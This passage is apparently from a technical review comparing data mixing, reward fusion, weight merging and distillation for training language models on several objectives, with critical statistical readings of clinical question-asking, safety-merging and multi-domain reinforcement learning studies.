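This check shows that the intended attribute changed, but not that the others stayed the same. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) adds a judge that scores answers without seeing the criterion, which helps test whether the criterion explains why one answer in a pair ranks higher.

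Varying one attribute at a time also avoids most of the voting problem with pooled labels. If two versions of a question differ only in clarity, the other attributes give no reason to prefer either version. A reward model can then fit the whole pool by scoring each question as the sum of its six attribute scores. The theory therefore predicts that data mixing and reward fusion will favour much the same questions on data like these.

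### How Li and colleagues ran each method

The experiments used models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. For data mixing, Li and colleagues pooled the pairs from all six attributes. With DPO, they trained one policy directly on the pool. With PPO, they fitted one reward model to the pool and trained a policy against it.

For reward fusion, which they ran only with PPO, they trained six reward models, averaged their weights, and used the merged model to score the policy's questions. For policy fusion, they trained one policy per attribute, with either DPO or PPO, and combined the policies' weights. They lacked the computing power to run PPO the same way on the larger model, so the 8-billion-parameter comparison covers only data mixing and policy fusion with DPO.

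The win rate measures question quality. It is the share of pairwise comparisons in which a language-model judge prefers the trained model's question.

Simulated consultations measure diagnostic accuracy, using the MediQ framework. One language model plays the patient and answers from the patient's record. The doctor's side starts with partial information, can ask questions for up to 15 turns, and then chooses one of four answers. An unmodified Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters decides when to stop asking and which answer to choose, so only the model that writes the questions varies. OpenAI's o1 model helped turn 302 forum threads into test cases.

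| Training | Combination | Win rate | Diagnostic accuracy | Correct cases out of 302 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 3B | Data mixing | 68.6% | 85.0% | 257 |
| DPO, 3B | Policy fusion | 65.0% | 87.8% | 265 |
| DPO, 8B | Data mixing | 68.2% | 88.7% | 268 |
| DPO, 8B | Policy fusion | 65.1% | 88.1% | 266 |
| PPO, 3B | Data mixing | 97.3% | 84.8% | 256 |
| PPO, 3B | Reward fusion | 98.0% | 84.4% | 255 |
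| PPO, 3B | Policy fusion | 64.8% | 86.8% | 262 |

The last column converts the percentages to the nearest whole number of cases.

Data mixing had a higher win rate than policy fusion in all three comparisons, by 3 to 4 points with DPO and by 32.5 points with PPO. Reward fusion had the highest win rate, but it beat data mixing with PPO by only 0.6 points. These two methods also differed by just one case in diagnostic accuracy. The theory suggests such similar results for pairs that vary one attribute at a time, but the two methods may not perform as similarly on other kinds of data. When *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) combined preference data from successive rounds of training, pooling all the data worked best, while averaging reward models' weights did no better than using the latest reward model.

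On the smaller model, policy fusion led data mixing in diagnostic accuracy by 2.7 points with DPO and 2.0 points with PPO, but on the larger model, data mixing led by 0.7 points. Li and colleagues conclude that "greater attribute separation leads to improved diagnostic accuracy".

### Which differences are larger than chance

The diagnostic results are too noisy to support that conclusion. With 302 cases, each accuracy score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of nearly 3. Policy fusion's largest lead over data mixing, 2.7 points, is therefore about one standard error. Across the three comparisons, policy fusion solved 12 more cases out of 906 than data mixing did.

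The models faced the same cases, so a paired test, which uses only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong, could be more sensitive. But a lead of eight cases would pass the usual 5% threshold only if the two models differed on at most 12 of the 302 cases, for example if policy fusion alone were right on ten and data mixing alone on two. MediQ samples text with some randomness over several turns, so even two runs of the same model might differ on more than 12 cases.

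*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports paired tests for a similar comparison. It merges two specialists and compares the result with a model trained jointly on the same data, using AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 6.6% to between 12% and 16%, but no difference between the trained models was significant. The p-value for joint training against one of the merges was 0.66. This doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, since a small benchmark can miss a real difference.

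The choice of training pairs changed accuracy by about as much as ALFA's accuracy gaps, which is another sign that those gaps are small. For policy fusion with DPO, removing the pairs that failed GPT-4o's check raised accuracy by 2.3 points on the smaller model and 2.0 on the larger one.

The test also had little room to reward better questions. The patient records contain only information that people on the forum asked for or volunteered, so the simulated patient may have no answer if a model asks a better question than they did. The model that chooses the final answer scored 86.75% even with the complete record, which Li and colleagues describe as an upper bound. Three of the trained models exceeded that score, and the researchers suggest that good questions helped the model to reason. The largest margin was six cases, so chance could also explain the higher scores.

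The answer key, which consists of o1's answers, is also imperfect. It matched the majority choice of human experts in 88.6% of cases, and agreement among the experts was moderate to substantial. Small differences between models near 88% accuracy may partly reflect how often they match o1's answers in ambiguous cases.

The difference in win rates under PPO is far too large to be sampling error. If the judge assessed all 620 test questions, the gap of more than 32 points between policy fusion and the other two methods is well over ten standard errors. Both DPO gaps favour data mixing, but each is only a little over one standard error.

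Human experts also liked the questions from reward fusion with PPO. Twelve health workers, including nurses, pharmacists and physicians, passed a screening test, and two or three of them ranked the questions for each of 100 patients. The reward-fusion model scored 86.3% in their comparisons, which also included policy fusion with PPO. The experts did not rank either data-mixing model, so the evidence on data mixing comes only from the automated judge.

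Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the judge's scores and the experts'. That figure probably overstates how well the judge can separate similar methods. The experts ranked questions from only six sources, and one model far ahead of the rest can produce a high correlation almost by itself. A better reason to trust the judge is that, in a separate comparison against questions from several ALFA models and the coarse model, expert-written questions won 50.5% of the time and non-expert questions 35.9%.

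The high win rates might also reflect a preference for questions that ask for more details. In one published example, a woman asks why her husband wakes up drenched in sweat. The experts' top choice, from the reward-fusion model, asks what the sweating feels like, whether the heat is deep or mild, and which parts of the body sweat. Asking for several details at once has an obvious advantage when judges compare single turns, but it might be less useful in a conversation that allows many questions. This example doesn't show that PPO generally produced longer questions, and comparing questions of equal length would help show whether length contributed to the win rates.

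### Unequal amounts of training

Data mixing and policy fusion with DPO use the same pairs, but the final models don't receive the same amount of training. DPO made one pass through the data in batches of 256, which gives about 270 updates to the single policy trained on the pooled data and between 40 and 49 to each specialist. The specialists' updates add up to about the same total, but merging averages their changes instead of adding them. If six task vectors have equal weight and point in unrelated directions, the merged model keeps only a sixth of each.

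The difference also appears in the theory. If each pair varies one attribute, a policy trained to the optimum on the pool maximises the sum of the six attribute rewards. An equal-weight product of specialists maximises their average. For the same $\beta$, the two policies are

$$\pi_{\text{pool}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_k r_k/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{\text{fused}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_k r_k/(6\beta)}$$

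Policy fusion is then equivalent to data mixing with a KL penalty six times as strong, so it may produce smaller changes even if separating the attributes itself has no benefit.

Li and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ for DPO and found little difference when they tried values from 0.1 to 4, which is some evidence against this explanation. If the strength of the penalty explained the results, varying it that much should have changed them. But training may have stopped well short of the optimum, in which case the number of updates would matter more than $\beta$.

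The reward scale can't fully explain the PPO results, because reward fusion also averages six reward models and still reached a 98% win rate. The results more likely differ because reward fusion runs PPO once towards a shared target, while policy fusion averages the weights of six specialists trained in separate runs. The specialists may have moved in different directions and ended up too far apart for averaging to work well.

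One could test these explanations by enlarging the merged task vector so that its coefficients sum to more than one. If the win rate rose towards that of data mixing and diagnostic accuracy fell, the original difference would probably reflect how far each model had moved from its starting point. Combining the specialists' logits instead of their weights would show how much the weight merging itself reduces performance.

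The methods also differ in how much computation they use. With PPO, data mixing and reward fusion each need one policy run, while policy fusion needs six. Training the single runs longer or the specialists less could equalize computation for a comparison.

*One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) holds more of these factors constant in a comparison for humanoid robots. Its four versions share the same architecture, observations and separate rewards for each style of movement. They differ in the stage of PPO at which they combine the objectives. For example, one combines the rewards before estimating advantages, while another first estimates an advantage for each objective. This design isolates the effect of where the objectives are combined better than ALFA's does, but every version uses a single training run, so it does not test policy fusion.

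The amount of data also complicates ALFA's comparison with a simpler baseline. Li and colleagues trained "coarse" models on pairs that differ in overall quality rather than in a named attribute. The attribute-trained models diagnosed more accurately and generally did as well or better on MedQA, a harder medical benchmark that they hadn't trained on. But the coarse models had 12,939 training pairs, less than a fifth as many as the six attributes together, so the extra data could explain some of the benefit. The judge gave the two approaches similar win rates, and the experts slightly preferred the coarse DPO model to policy fusion with DPO.

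### Whether the attributes conflicted

Li and colleagues also removed one attribute at a time from the smaller DPO policy-fusion model and tested the general and clinical attributes as separate groups.

| Attributes in the merged policy | Win rate | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 65.0% | 87.8% |
| Without clarity | 62.7% | 85.1% |
| Without focus | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| Without answerability | 64.6% | 84.1% |
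| Without medical accuracy | 64.0% | 84.1% |
| Without relevance | 63.4% | 84.4% |
| Without avoiding diagnostic bias | 62.6% | 81.8% |
| Clarity, focus and answerability only | 62.9% | 81.8% |
| Clinical attributes only | 66.1% | 86.1% |

Removing focus lowered the win rate by 1.0 point and accuracy by 3.3 points. If focus conflicted strongly with the other attributes, at least one of these scores should have risen. Removing any other single attribute also lowered both scores. This is some evidence that the attributes worked together, but every removal is compared with the same full model. If that model scored well on the 302 cases by chance, every removal would look harmful.

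Avoiding diagnostic bias seems to have been the most useful attribute. Removing it lowered accuracy by 6 points, about two standard errors. This was the largest of six drops, so chance could have exaggerated it. Accuracy was just as low when only the general attributes remained, which fits the idea that clear and focused questions are not enough for diagnosis.

In the sample questions, the policy trained only on the general attributes asked clear, focused questions, but they were less relevant and sometimes suggested a diagnosis. The policy trained only on the clinical attributes sounded more professional but used medical terms that made its questions harder to answer. The clinical policy had the highest win rate, although its 1.1-point lead over the full model is within the noise.

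These scores can't show whether the attributes interfered with each other. The removal tests report an overall win rate, so a rise in medical accuracy could hide a fall in clarity. They also don't include any specialist on its own. A direct test would score each specialist on its own attribute and the merged policy on all six. The judge that checked the training pairs attribute by attribute could do this.

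*The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) finds a trade-off between correct diagnosis and efficient questioning when existing language models act as doctors. However, it compares finished models rather than the same model before and after training on one of these qualities. The trade-off therefore suggests where conflicts might arise but doesn't show that training on one quality damages the other.

### Asking well and knowing when to stop

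Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, criticise attribute training like ALFA's for improving individual questions without teaching a model when to end the conversation. In ALFA's test, a separate model makes that decision. Wei and colleagues instead train one model to ask the questions and decide when to stop, using 1,600 real conversations between pharmacists and patients, and test it on another 400.

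The question reward is 1 if the model asks for information that the pharmacist went on to obtain, 0.5 if the question is relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it is irrelevant. The stopping reward is 1 if the model's decision to continue or stop matches the pharmacist's. Removing one reward at a time gives a clearer picture of interference than ALFA's overall win rates:

| Rewards used with GRPO | Question score, 7B | Correct stops, 7B | Question score, 32B | Correct stops, 32B |
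|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.67 | 93% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Question reward only | 0.63 | 2% | 0.57 | 33% |
| Stopping reward only | 0.52 | 87% | 0.54 | 91% |

The smaller model did better on each skill when trained with both rewards than with that skill's reward alone. On the larger model, the only loss was 3 points in correct stops. The two skills may be unusually easy to combine, because the question score matters when the model should continue and the stopping score when it should end. ALFA's attributes all apply to the same question, so they have more chances to conflict.

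Wei and colleagues multiply the rewards so that a good question earns nothing when the decision to continue or stop is wrong. Leaving aside a small adjustment for format and length, the formula is

$$R = R_{\text{stop}}\,(1 + \beta R_{\text{question}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the importance of the question, rather than the strength of a KL penalty. They report a consistent slight advantage over adding the rewards, but their results are mixed. Multiplication had a higher total reward on the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.27 against 3.20, while addition was ahead on the 32-billion-parameter model, 3.19 against 3.15.

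*PrefPalette* (2025) keeps attributes separate to measure them rather than to train the final policy. It generates pairs that vary one attribute, much as ALFA does, and uses them to train a small predictor for each attribute. A preference model can then weight the attributes differently depending on context. Predictors like these could also score a policy before and after fusion, provided each one responds to its own attribute and not to other differences introduced when generating the pairs.

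## Mixing data versus merging models for helpfulness, honesty and safety

Merging may have done badly under PPO in the clinical test because the six specialists had moved too far apart to average. Researchers on general chat models have met the same problem, but several report that merging beats data mixing. The strength of that evidence depends on the merging rule and on the quality of the data mixture used for comparison.

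### The first merged policies

Training one policy per reward and averaging the weights dates from 2023. Rame and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-7B, using PPO and two reward models for summaries, one for completeness and one for factuality. They merged the two specialists in varying proportions and compared the results with score fusion, which trains a separate policy on each weighted sum of the rewards. Merging roughly matched score fusion with only two training runs. Measured by the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where lower is better, merging scored 0.367 and score fusion 0.340 on news articles. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186.

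*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied preferences that conflict. An answer could suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be concise or thorough, and be friendly or unfriendly. Picking one option from each pair gives eight combinations. The paper trained six policies with PPO, one for each option, and merged three at a time to match a combination. The main baseline was a single policy trained on all eight combinations, with the desired preferences in the prompt and the average of the three matching rewards as the training reward.

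GPT-4 preferred the merged policies to joint training in 53.0% of comparisons, excluding ties, but human judges preferred them in only 43.8%. With 50 prompts and eight combinations, each figure rests on at most 400 comparisons and has a standard error of at least 2.5 points. GPT-4's preference is therefore close to an even split, and the human result leans towards joint training. Merging did slightly better against a model fine-tuned on pooled example answers, the study's closest equivalent to data mixing, winning 53.4% of comparisons according to GPT-4 and 54.5% according to people.

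The clearer advantage of merging was that it required less training. When Jang and colleagues added two new styles, they had to train two more policies for merging, but had to retrain the joint policy on 16 combinations.

### Merging rules on four weights

Both methods use plain weighted averaging. Researchers have since proposed other merging rules, often to deal with specialist models that change the same parameter in opposite directions.

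Suppose a model starts with four weights, all equal to 10. Helpfulness training changes them to (16, 8, 11, 10), and safety training changes them to (14, 15, 10, 9). The task vectors are then (6, −2, 1, 0) and (4, 5, 0, −1). Both kinds of training increase the first weight, but they move the second in opposite directions.

| Rule | What it does here | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | Takes half of each specialist | 15, 11.5, 10.5, 9.5 |
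| Task arithmetic | Adds both task vectors in full | 20, 13, 11, 9 |
| SLERP | Goes halfway along an arc between the specialists | 15.2, 11.6, 10.6, 9.6 |
| TIES | Drops small changes, then settles conflicts of sign | 15, 15, 10, 10 |
| DARE | Drops random changes and enlarges the rest | 16, 15, 11, 9 in one draw |

Linear averaging shrinks any weight change found in only one specialist model. Task arithmetic can avoid this by using larger coefficients, but these risk overshooting where the specialists agree.

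SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, treats each model's weights as a vector and moves along an arc from one to the other:

$$\theta(t) = \frac{\theta_1 \sin(\Omega - t\Omega) + \theta_2 \sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the vectors and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a slightly shorter one, and SLERP corrects for this. In the example the angle is about 18 degrees, so each coefficient at the midpoint is 0.506 instead of 0.5. Fine-tuning usually turns a model's weight vector by a much smaller angle, so SLERP is almost identical to averaging.

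TIES first trims each task vector to its largest entries. Keeping half of them leaves (6, −2, 0, 0) and (4, 5, 0, 0). It then picks a sign for each weight, choosing positive for the second because +5 outweighs −2. Finally, it averages only the changes that have the chosen sign, which gives (5, 5, 0, 0). TIES therefore keeps the safety specialist's full change to the second weight and discards the helpfulness specialist's opposite change.

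DARE randomly deletes entries of each task vector and scales up the rest to keep the expected change the same. If it deletes half of the entries and doubles the others, two specialists' task vectors might become (12, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 10, 0, −2), which average to (6, 5, 1, −1). The deletion makes the specialists' changes less likely to fall on the same weight. DARE-TIES applies the deletion, then merges with TIES.

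### Safety and general quality in six languages

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared four of these rules with data mixing on Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. For merging, they trained one model on general instructions and another on safety data, then merged the two. For data mixing, they trained a single model on a mixture with about 15% safety data. They ran the comparison twice, once with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and once with DPO.

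The tests covered English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, with GPT-4 as the judge. The safety score is the reduction in harmful answers relative to the starting model, and the general score is the win rate against it.

| Model | Harm reduction, fine-tuning | Win rate, fine-tuning | Harm reduction, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
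| 15% safety data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Only safety data | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

In the headline result, SLERP with DPO beat the 15% mixture by 3.1 points on harm and 7.0 points on general quality. But the researchers had already trained a stronger baseline, a DPO model using only safety data, which also beat the 15% mixture on both measures, and by much more on harm. Compared with that model, SLERP's win rate is 3 points higher, but its harm reduction is more than 10 points smaller.

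Merging looks better with supervised fine-tuning. There, more safety data lowered the win rate, as expected, and SLERP beat the 15% mixture on both measures. The linear merge also beat the model trained without safety data on both measures.

The averages hide large differences between languages. With DPO, SLERP reduced harm by 18 points more than the 15% mixture did in Hindi and 13 points more in French, but 13 points less in English.

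These results are weaker evidence about the merging rules than they appear. TIES reduced harm the least of the four after fine-tuning and the most after DPO. SLERP should nearly match linear averaging for models this close together, yet it reduced harm by about 9 points more in both experiments, probably because Aakanksha and colleagues let the blend vary across the network for every rule except linear averaging. The coefficients matter too. In a separate test, a linear merge reduced harm more than the 15% mixture did once the safety model had a weight of 0.3, although the linear merge in the main comparison reduced harm less than the mixture.

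Merging the fine-tuned models first and then running DPO on the merged model reduced harm by 61.2%, with a win rate of 74.0%. Running DPO first and merging afterwards reduced harm by 57.8%, with a win rate of 78.0%. Developers can therefore combine merging with further training, and the order affects the balance between safety and general quality.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison under the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* They applied DPO to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both already trained on preferences. Their ten preference data sets fall into five groups by what the annotators judged, such as honesty alone or helpfulness and harmlessness together. They trained one specialist model on each group and merged the five.

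They compared three ways of mixing data with 13 merging methods. One mixing method used fixed ratios, another selected examples with a reward model called ArmoRM, and the third used Hummer, which measures how much preference data sets conflict and filters them accordingly. Two of the merging methods, TSVM and the researchers' own RESM, treat each layer's change as a matrix, keep its strongest directions, and adjust the directions from different specialists so that they overlap less. RESM also gives less weight to changes that look like noise and sets the number of directions to keep separately for each layer.

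The table gives the Llama scores for the best mixture and three of the merges. "Gain" is the average of the percentage improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the original model.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe replies | Harmless requests answered | Gain, Llama | Gain, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – | – |
| Hummer mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% | 1.5% |
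| Rewarded Soups | 59.9 | 57.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.6% | −0.2% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% | 3.4% |

On each model, four of the 13 merging methods beat Hummer, the best data mixture, but only TSVM and RESM did so on both. Two of the four leads on Mistral were 0.05 points or less. Merging instead of mixing therefore did not help much by itself.

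Merging also did worse than mixing on some objectives. On Llama, none of the merges matched the helpfulness of the two better mixtures, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge for RESM. On Mistral, all 13 merges scored below all three mixtures on honesty, although the closest were within a point. The honesty test has 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The smallest Mistral gaps could therefore be due to chance, as could RESM's 2.6-point lead over Hummer on Llama honesty.

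Most of the overall gain on Llama comes from the harmlessness score, which averages two tests. One measures how often the model replies safely to dangerous prompts. The other measures how often it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. The original Llama refused nearly three quarters of these harmless requests, so it had a lot of room to improve. RESM answered 69% of them, but it replied safely to dangerous prompts slightly less often than the original, and less often than the mixture. On Mistral, RESM did better than the mixture on both tests.

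The Mistral specialists also give a direct example of interference. Training one specialist on joint judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness cut its honesty score from 62.2 to 50.6. Merges that included this specialist mostly brought the score back to about 60, and the mixtures to about 62.

### Training the branches to be mergeable

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, trace bad merges to the specialist models being merged rather than the merging rule. They fine-tuned small base models on example answers for mathematics, coding and instruction following. As the coding specialist's share of a two-way merge increased, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from about 85% to below 50%. Another merge combined a model that reasons at length with one that answers directly. A user should be able to switch between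 the two modes, but the merged model behaved like whichever specialist had the larger weight, regardless of the prompt.

They attribute this to specialists trained on one objective drifting into distant regions of weight space, with poor models in between. The usual argument for weight averaging relies on a shared starting point, but on this account that isn't enough. To fix this, they train each branch on a biased mixture, for example 70% mathematics and 30% code for one branch and the reverse for the other. Merges of these branches did well on both subjects across a wide range of proportions.

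The full method repeats this in rounds:

1. Train one branch per objective from the current model. In the first round, each branch sees only its own data.
2. Merge the branches in many proportions and test every result.
3. Make the merge with the best average score the starting model for the next round.
4. For each objective, find the merge that does best on it without falling below a set standard on the others, and use its proportions to set that branch's next data mixture.

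If the best mathematics merge after round one is 80% mathematics branch and 20% coding branch, the next mathematics branch trains on data in those proportions. This relies on an approximation from an earlier method, MergeMix, that two fine-tuned models merged in some ratio behave much like one model trained on data mixed in that ratio. Testing a merge takes far less compute than training on a new mixture.

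The iterative version had the highest average score on both base models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, but on MATH-500 with the Qwen model, an ordinary linear merge with well-chosen weights scored 83.1 against its 82.4. Kim and colleagues found the largest gains over MergeMix in instruction following. The method used 70–75% as much training as the single-objective specialists, not counting the computation needed to test the merges.

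The evidence that drift is the cause is weaker than the evidence that the remedy works. A mathematics branch trained on 30% code can already write code, so a merge of two such mixed branches would probably do well on both subjects even if the distance between them were unchanged. One could separate the two explanations by training pure specialists for fewer steps, so that they end up as close together as the mixed branches, and then merging them.

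*Bone Soups* applies a similar idea to rewards. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, train each branch on a weighted sum in which one reward dominates and the others share the remainder. They explain why with a model that has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and two rewards:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2 - (y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2 - 4(y+1)^2$$

The specialists end up at the peaks of their rewards, (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (2, 0). The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), because the second reward is four times as sensitive to $y$, and averaging the peaks does not account for that. If the branches instead train on 60/40 and 40/60 weighted sums of the rewards, their average is about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the optimum.

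The example is a little unfair to ordinary merging, since it uses the user's weights directly as merging coefficients. The average reward is −3.5 at (2, 0) and −2.6 at the optimum. Giving the second specialist a coefficient of 0.71 instead of 0.5 raises the reward to −2.86, which closes about 70% of the gap without new training. Rame and colleagues instead choose coefficients on validation data. Mixed branches close the rest of the gap because they start nearer the best compromises.

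That closeness narrows the range of balances that merging can reach by averaging the branches. With branches at 60/40 and 40/60, a user who wants a 50/50 balance gets the average. For an 80/20 balance, the same arithmetic gives coefficients of 2 and −1, well outside the range between the two branches. Xie and colleagues therefore keep the dominant reward's share above one half and use short training runs to choose it. A follow-up, *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), argues that changing weights is still an indirect way to control text, and adds a second merged model that adjusts the first one's predictions at each token.

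### Whether the mixtures were tuned

Branches can train on mixed data before being merged, so the choice between mixing and merging is a matter of degree. At one extreme, each branch trains only on its own objective, which is ordinary policy fusion. At the other, all branches train on the same equal mixture, and merging them amounts to averaging repeated runs of data mixing. The best amount of mixing before merging could be at either extreme or anywhere between.

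None of these experiments settles that question, partly because the researchers searched the merging options more thoroughly than the mixing options:

| Study | Mixtures tested | Merges tested |
|---|---|---|
| Aakanksha and colleagues | 0%, 15% and 100% safety data, with 15% as the baseline | Four rules, with a search over five blend values |
| Yang and colleagues | Three fixed ratios and two ways of selecting data | 13 methods |
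| Kim and colleagues | One ratio chosen by testing merges, and an equal mixture in two smaller tests | Grid search for linear merging, and an automated search for their own method |

Aakanksha and colleagues tested nothing between 15% and 100% safety data, although the DPO results suggest a better mixture may lie there. Yang and colleagues tried ratios of 1/5, 1/10 and 1/20 and kept the best, usually 1/10. They also report trying several $\beta$ values and learning rates for the specialists and keeping the best model for each group.

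The best merge is also more likely to score well by luck because more merges than mixtures were tested. If all 16 methods tested by Yang and colleagues were equally good, and each measured gain had independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the 13 merges would still lead the best of the three mixtures by about 0.8 points on average. The honesty test alone adds an error of more than one point to the gain, so luck could account for much of the lead on Mistral. It probably can't explain RESM's lead of nearly 5 points on Llama.

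Kim and colleagues come closest to tuning a mixture, since MergeMix searches many ratios. But it does so indirectly, by testing merges of single-objective specialists, and Kim and colleagues say such merges can fail. If the specialists are too far apart, their merges may be a poor guide to the best data ratio.

Their comparisons with ordinary mixtures are smaller. In one, they applied the recipe found on the Qwen3 model unchanged to a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The recipe averaged 37.5 across three tests, compared with 34.1 for an equal merge of specialists and 33.4 for an equal mixture, though the equal merge scored 5 points higher than the recipe in mathematics. In the test with two reasoning modes, the ordinary mixture also kept the modes apart, unlike the plain merge. Mixture-trained merging improved on the ordinary mixture mainly by using fewer tokens for similar or better accuracy.

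Merging lets researchers try new coefficients without further training, and these comparisons partly reflect that advantage. With a fixed budget, merging may therefore find a better trade-off even if the best possible data mixture is just as good. A fair test would give both methods the same total budget for training and evaluation, choose the mixing ratio and merging coefficients on separate validation prompts, and compare whole Pareto fronts, as Rame and colleagues did for score fusion.

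Most of these comparisons also involve objectives that largely concern different prompts, which makes them easier to reconcile than objectives that apply to the same answer, such as clarity and brevity. Bone Soups and Personalized Soups apply several rewards to the same answer, but their main comparisons are with other ways of combining rewards. Li and colleagues' clinical test remains the most direct comparison of mixing and merging for objectives that apply to the same answer, and its judges preferred the questions produced with data mixing.

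## Mixing, merging and distilling across task domains

Two 2026 studies compare data mixing and policy fusion more fairly by training the specialists and the mixed model from the same starting point on the same pool of prompts. Wu and colleagues' study and *To Mix or To Merge*, by Wang, Long and colleagues, both cover mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and tool use. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing the final number with a reference solution or running the code against tests.

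In both studies the methods perform similarly on average, but their results differ on instruction following. Mixing lost much of the specialist's gain in Wu and colleagues' experiments and none of it in the other study.

### How the student learns from its teachers

Both studies also test multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Each prompt $x$ goes to the specialist $\pi_k$ for its domain $k$, and training minimises

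$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{k,\; x \sim \mathcal{D}_k,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k$ is the set of prompts for domain $k$ and $y$ is the student's own answer. Each term compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. To save computation, Wu and colleagues look only at the token that the student actually chose and use

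$$\hat A_t = \log \pi_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

as its advantage. Suppose the student gave the token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is 0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3. Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, the advantage equals minus the KL divergence.

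GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the training signal doesn't show where a solution went wrong. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates how distillation differs, using a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan that a small student model treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave low probability to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before. This token-level feedback makes distillation fast. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the student made at least 70% of its total gain in the first 100 of 300 steps.

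Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, also tried comparing the student and teacher on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. Each token contributes $p \log(p/q)$ to the divergence, where $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ the teacher's. This term is lowest at $p = q/e$, so summing over only some of the tokens would push the student towards about 37% of the teacher's probability on each. Adding $q - p$ to each term corrects this by moving the minimum to $p = q$. The corrected version did about as well as the simpler one.

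No checker reward appears in the loss, so the student learns to resemble the teacher even where the teacher is wrong.

### Similar averages, different strengths

Wu and colleagues started from two finished chat models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. They trained one specialist per domain for 300 steps and the mixed model for 800. The table shows five of their eight benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench v6 (coding), IFBench (following checkable instructions) and BFCL (tool use). Each score averages 32 samples per question, and the specialist rows give the score of the specialist trained for the domain being tested.

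| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | BFCL | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 49.1 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 30.3 | 63.9 | 57.0 |
| 4B, specialists | 52.3 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 | 72.2 | 63.9 |
| 4B, merging | 54.9 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 41.0 | 71.8 | 63.7 |
| 4B, mixing | 53.0 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 39.8 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| 4B, distillation | 51.2 | 62.3 | 63.1 | 47.3 | 72.4 | 63.3 |
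| 8B, original | 19.0 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 25.9 | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| 8B, specialists | 39.2 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 42.8 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| 8B, merging | 41.4 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 53.7 |
| 8B, mixing | 45.7 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
| 8B, distillation | 37.1 | 52.2 | 51.1 | 42.8 | 62.2 | 53.2 |

The average scores of the mixed, merged and distilled models differ by at most 1.4 points at either model size, but the larger mixed model beats the larger distilled one by 8.6 points on AIME 2025. On IFBench, the smaller distilled model keeps 91% of the specialist's gain, compared with 57% for the merged model and 51% for the mixed model.

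The ranking by average depends heavily on the 2025 and 2026 AIME sets, which make up a quarter of the average but have only 30 problems each. Without them, distillation has the highest average on both models. On the smaller model, it scores 66.3, against 65.5 for merging and 64.4 for mixing, and on the larger model the three averages are within 0.6 points. The overall averages are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method, and the differences by domain are more useful.

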